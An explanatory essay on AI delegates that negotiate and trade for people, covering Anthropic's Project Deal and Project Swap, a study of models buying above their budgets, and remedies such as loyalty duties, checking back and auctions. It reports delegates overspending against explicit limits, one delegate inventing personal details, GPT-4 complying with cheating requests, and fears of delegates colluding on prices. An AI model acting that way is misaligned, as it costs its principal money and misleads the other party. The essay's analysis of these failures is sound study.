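Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a bicycle, and the buyer's delegate believes the buyer would pay up to $100. The delegates agree on $80 and calculate a joint gain of $40. But the buyer had only told his delegate that he liked cycling, and this bicycle is worth $50 to him. The seller gains $20 and the buyer loses $30, so together they are $10 worse off than without the deal. Someone who saw only the delegates' figures would wrongly conclude that the deal had made the buyer and seller better off.

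A delegate can also know its principal's wishes but fail to follow them, for example by spending more than it was allowed to. Or it can follow them and still lose most of the joint gains to a delegate that bargains better.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

In Project Deal, Claude delegates traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic ran this market at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Each delegate had $100 to spend. Its only information about its principal's wishes came from an interview of less than ten minutes, which covered what to buy and sell, prices and negotiating style. The delegates posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language in an office chat channel.

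Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned how the markets differed, and which one was real, only after answering a survey. In the real market, which was all Opus, delegates closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

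The $4,000 is the amount of money that changed hands, not the joint gains. Selling a bicycle for $80 adds $80 to the total whether the buyer values it at $100 or $50. The survey is better evidence that the principals gained, since people were broadly satisfied with their delegates and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service.

Some of the deals show how little information the delegates had. One delegate bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately the delegate had guessed his taste, but most people have little use for a second one. When two delegates arranged for one principal to spend a day with the other's dog, one delegate made up personal details, such as a recent move to a new home. That did no harm between colleagues, but a delegate that invented details about a used car could seriously mislead a buyer.

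### What the stronger model was worth

The same items were for sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could estimate how the model affected the price, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. On average, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

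Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku, compared with $18.63 when both had Opus. The $5.55 gap overstates the effect because it doesn't compare the same items. The $2.45 estimate is a better guide, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may be slightly too high if Opus delegates were better at spotting good opportunities.

These price differences move money from one principal to another without changing the joint gains. The losses should roughly even out if everybody buys and sells and chance decides who has the better delegate, but not if shops always have the better one. Somebody who bought 100 such items through Haiku would pay about $245 more than through Opus.

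In the mixed markets, participants also completed about two more deals on average when they had Opus. Haiku might have missed deals that would have benefited both sides, or Opus delegates may just have reached the same deals sooner, leaving fewer for Haiku. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, with an average of 199 in the three that weren't real. Unless the second all-Opus market was unusually busy, the mixed markets closed at least as many deals as the real one, which suggests that the weaker delegates mainly lost deals to stronger ones.

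The participants' instructions mattered much less than the model. Some asked their delegates to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive negotiation didn't pay less either.

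### Losing without noticing

Participants who got worse deals mostly didn't realise it. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. The average can be near 4 even if some deals are unfair, because deals unfair to the buyer offset deals unfair to the seller. But participants were also about equally satisfied with the two models' deals.

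The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, but 28 people could be too few to detect a real preference. People may also care more about which items they got than about paying $2 more for them.

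Project Deal has several other limits. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the delegates, and they traded with colleagues. Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Claude represented both sides of every deal, so the experiment didn't test how it would negotiate with another developer's delegate. Only the all-Opus market led to real exchanges, so nobody paid more or received less because of Haiku. The experiment had no comparison group of people trading for themselves, so nobody knows whether the employees would have found as many good deals with an ordinary noticeboard.

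### What a delegate can learn in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly whether delegates understand their principals. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. A delegate then traded for each person on an open trading floor, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and Claude's ranking of the same books, based only on the chat, agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs of books.

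Ten books make 45 pairs, so the delegate put about 27 of them in the right order, compared with about 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the delegate could still make many bad trades. Suppose it swaps one book for another that it ranks higher. If it is right 61 percent of the time, and a mistake disappoints its principal as much as a correct swap pleases her, she gets only 22 percent (61 minus 39) of the benefit that a delegate with perfect knowledge of her taste would bring. The true figure may be higher, because a delegate is probably more accurate about books its principal feels very differently about.

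Anthropic found that the book delegates traded well. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the delegates often didn't know enough about what their principals wanted, not because they bargained badly. This is the reverse of the problem in the used-car trade, where dealers know quite well what a car is worth to them and still fail to agree.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the delegates were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The cooperative delegates were twice as likely to accept a book they ranked lower, but their principals lost little, since ruthless delegates scored only 0.02 points more on average. Delegates using Opus scored 0.12 points more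 than those using Haiku, about six times the difference between the two sets of instructions.

These scores measured success by Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's own. They show that Opus was better at getting the books it predicted its principal would want, but she wouldn't necessarily enjoy them. If missing information caused most of the shortfall, a longer interview might help people more than a better model or tougher instructions.

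Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter more. In the MIT competition, every delegate used the same model, yet their results differed widely. Anthropic notes a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which the way people instructed their delegates affected the results. The MIT competitors could practise and revise their instructions, while the Project Deal volunteers described what they wanted in one short interview. This may explain why instructions mattered more in the competition. Ordinary users are probably more like the volunteers.

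### Delegates that overspend

A delegate may disobey even precise instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both delegates knew the retail price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's delegate had a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price, reveal the budget only if necessary, and reject any offer above it. The researchers tested nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 products, with five budgets for each product, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost.

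| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below its cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three tighter budgets, where the rates must have been higher than the averages in the table. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, summarized the study in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), which gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sells for $1,000. The delegate got a discount but agreed to pay $900.

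Overspending is more serious than bargaining badly because it can leave the principal worse off than if there had been no deal. A delegate that respects its limit can at worst leave its principal with none of the joint gains. If the iPhone was worth only $500 to the buyer, he lost $400. A delegate can stay within budget by rarely buying anything, however. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of overspending but also closed fewer deals than most models, and some of the deals it missed would have benefited both sides.

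Generous budgets caused a different kind of mistake. When buyers' delegates could spend 20 percent more than the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. Often the seller's delegate asked about the budget, the buyer's delegate revealed it, the seller's delegate raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer's delegate accepted. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never paid more than retail.

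Delegates with more to spend also tended to accept the first price within their budget. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that smaller budgets made delegates bargain harder, but part of the gap follows from the study's design, because a buyer whose limit is well below the retail price can't buy without a large discount.

Some buyers' delegates kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds. This happened most often with weaker models and low budgets. It wastes computing power but costs the principal much less than a bad purchase.

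### When one side has the better delegate

Zhu and colleagues also measured what a weak delegate costs. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Buyers with a weak delegate paid 1 to 2 percent more than buyers with a strong one when the seller's delegate was strong. Sellers with a weak delegate received 7 to 14 percent less than sellers with a strong one when the buyer's delegate was strong.

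The paper and the Stanford summary both describe the seller's loss as up to 14 percent of profit, but the calculation compares the prices buyers paid. The loss of profit would usually be much larger. Suppose a seller pays $800 for something that normally sells for $1,000. If the price drops by 14 percent to $860, the seller's profit falls from $200 to $60, a loss of 70 percent.

The percentages are also less general than they look. They come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably accounts for most of the result. The seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. The choice of seller model changed the discount by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but the choice of buyer model changed it by only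 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The two studies may differ because both sides in Zhu and colleagues' experiment started from a known retail price, while the Project Deal sellers were pricing used belongings.

The models that got the best prices didn't always earn the most. OpenAI's o3 was the best at keeping prices high as a seller and low as a buyer, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-3.5 closed many deals at thin margins and earned the least. GPT-4.1 got good prices on plenty of deals and had the highest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5. Larger versions of the same model also bargained better than smaller ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may stay within a budget more reliably, but they wouldn't close the gap between people who can pay for the best model and people who can't.

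The two Anthropic projects and the price negotiations by Zhu and colleagues test different conditions for delegates to do better than people. Project Swap mainly tests whether delegates learn what their principals want, which determines whether the joint gains are real. Project Deal and the price negotiations mainly test whether the quality of the delegate decides who gets those gains. Progress on one condition doesn't guarantee progress on the other, since skilled negotiators could still trade the wrong books, and a delegate that knows exactly what its principal wants could still be talked into a bad price.

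### Duties of loyalty

One proposed remedy borrows from the rules for people who act for others. Clubic compares delegates to the French *mandat*, which the Civil Code has regulated since 1804. Under a *mandat*, one person acts in another's name and can't exceed the powers that person has granted. This law doesn't apply directly to delegates because they aren't legal persons, but developers could build a similar duty into their models.

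Anthropic has consulted law firms about how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by NDTV Profit, and is developing "negotiating norms" for delegates whose principals have conflicting interests. It is also reportedly considering how wary a delegate should be of another company's AI system without becoming paranoid.

A delegate's loyalty can harm other people. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents often refused to cheat when asked, while GPT-4 nearly always complied. A duty of loyalty without a duty of honesty would make delegates more useful to dishonest principals. If the norms also require a delegate to consider the other side's interests, the principal loses something. In Project Swap that loss was small, and some principals would accept it willingly. One Project Deal volunteer wanted his colleagues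 to think of him as nice, not as a haggler, so a ruthless delegate would have been disloyal to him.

If one developer's delegates concede more than others do, customers who want the best price, such as someone selling a used car, will go elsewhere, just as kind models disappeared from the population that Tewolde and colleagues simulated. Developers could agree on common norms, but an agreement about how hard delegates may bargain over prices could weaken competition. In July 2026, according to Clubic, France's competition authority reported companies' fears that delegates negotiating prices with each other might collude. The authority also called for open standards, so that no dominant company would set the rules of this market alone.

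Enforcing a duty also requires somebody to notice when a delegate breaks it. People usually complain about a human broker after discovering a bad deal, but the Project Deal participants didn't recognise their bad deals even when they saw alternative results. With software, unlike with a human broker, an auditor could rerun the same negotiation using a different model and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. But this requires access to the other side's delegate, and it would be most expensive in markets with many small deals.

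### Checking back with the principal

A delegate could also ask its principal before it commits. Anthropic says the complete lack of human involvement in Project Deal doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use delegates in the real world.

Asking the principal is more worthwhile when the delegate knows her less well and when more is at stake. Suppose a purchase would leave her $10 better off if the delegate has judged her taste correctly, and $10 worse off if it hasn't. If the delegate is right 61 percent of the time, as with pairs of books, buying without asking gains her $2.20 on average (0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 10). If it asks and she turns down the bad purchases, she gains $6.10 on average. Asking is therefore worth up to $3.90, or about nine minutes of her time at $25 an hour. If the delegate is right 95 percent of the time, asking is worth only 50 cents, or just over a minute.

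If only 10 cents are at stake, asking the principal is worth less than six seconds of their time, even for the delegate that is right in 61 percent of cases. The argument that delegates make bargaining easier depends heavily on such small deals, like the fees of a few cents that a delivery truck would pay to each household on a street. Checking back on these deals would take up the time that delegates are supposed to save, so a delegate has to understand its principal well enough to act alone.

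Being able to ask its principal for new instructions can also weaken a delegate's position, because, as Schelling pointed out, a negotiator who can't change his instructions can hold out for more. In the sealed environment that Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions, the investor's delegate can't ask the investor whether the idea is worth the price without revealing the idea.

Spending limits are easier to protect. The separate software that can keep a buyer's maximum price secret from the delegate could also refuse any payment above it, which would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase. The delegate might still waste time negotiating deals that the software then blocks. Tastes are harder to keep secret from the delegate, because it has to know them to choose well. A longer interview or access to past purchases would help it choose, but would also give it more to reveal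 if another delegate tricks it.

Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the study by Zhu and colleagues, told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't trust an AI system to negotiate his next car purchase. He advises people to use delegates mainly to search for information. That would keep much of the benefit of easier search but leave the bargaining to people.

### Equal access

If better models get better prices, another remedy is to give everyone a good model. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, thinks delegates could help people who have never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. But she warns that they could reinforce existing advantages if the best ones go mainly to richer people. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal delegates, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers of two of its paid plans. Meta charges for use of its Muse model beyond a free allowance.

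Leaving people to buy better delegates for themselves can create a social dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller both have Haiku, and upgrading to Opus costs each of them $1 per deal. By Anthropic's estimates, upgrading gets the seller $2.68 more and saves the buyer $2.45. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with neither upgrading, assuming that the upgrade affects only the price.

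| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps Haiku** | Seller 0, buyer 0 | Seller −$2.45, buyer +$1.45 |
| **Seller upgrades** | Seller +$1.68, buyer −$2.68 | Seller −$0.77, buyer −$1.23 |

Each side does better by upgrading its model, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, the price barely changes and both are worse off. Public funding of the kind Krier suggests would stop richer people from pulling ahead, but somebody would still pay for computing power whose effects mostly cancel out. Upgrading both models could be worthwhile if better models also found deals that weaker ones miss.

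A marketplace could instead provide the same model to both sides. Neither side would then have a better model, but principals who write better instructions could still get better deals. One company would also supply the model on both sides of every deal, and it might have reasons to favour sellers who pay it fees. Anthropic thinks that sellers using the same model may collude more easily.

Better market rules could make a delegate's skill matter less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly and settle conflicting preferences. In one common type, bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Bidding less doesn't lower the price you pay and risks losing the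 item, and bidding more risks winning at a price above its value. A simple delegate that bids honestly therefore does as well as the most skilful one.

In Project Deal, several people wanted the same lab-grown ruby, and the seller's delegate sold it for $65 when running Opus and $35 when running Haiku. An auction could have removed most of that difference. It wouldn't work as well for an item that only one person wants, because the seller would have no second bid to set the price. Auctions also depend on delegates bidding accurately. If a delegate estimates that a $50 bicycle is worth $100 to its principal, it will bid $100, and the principal may pay $90 for it.
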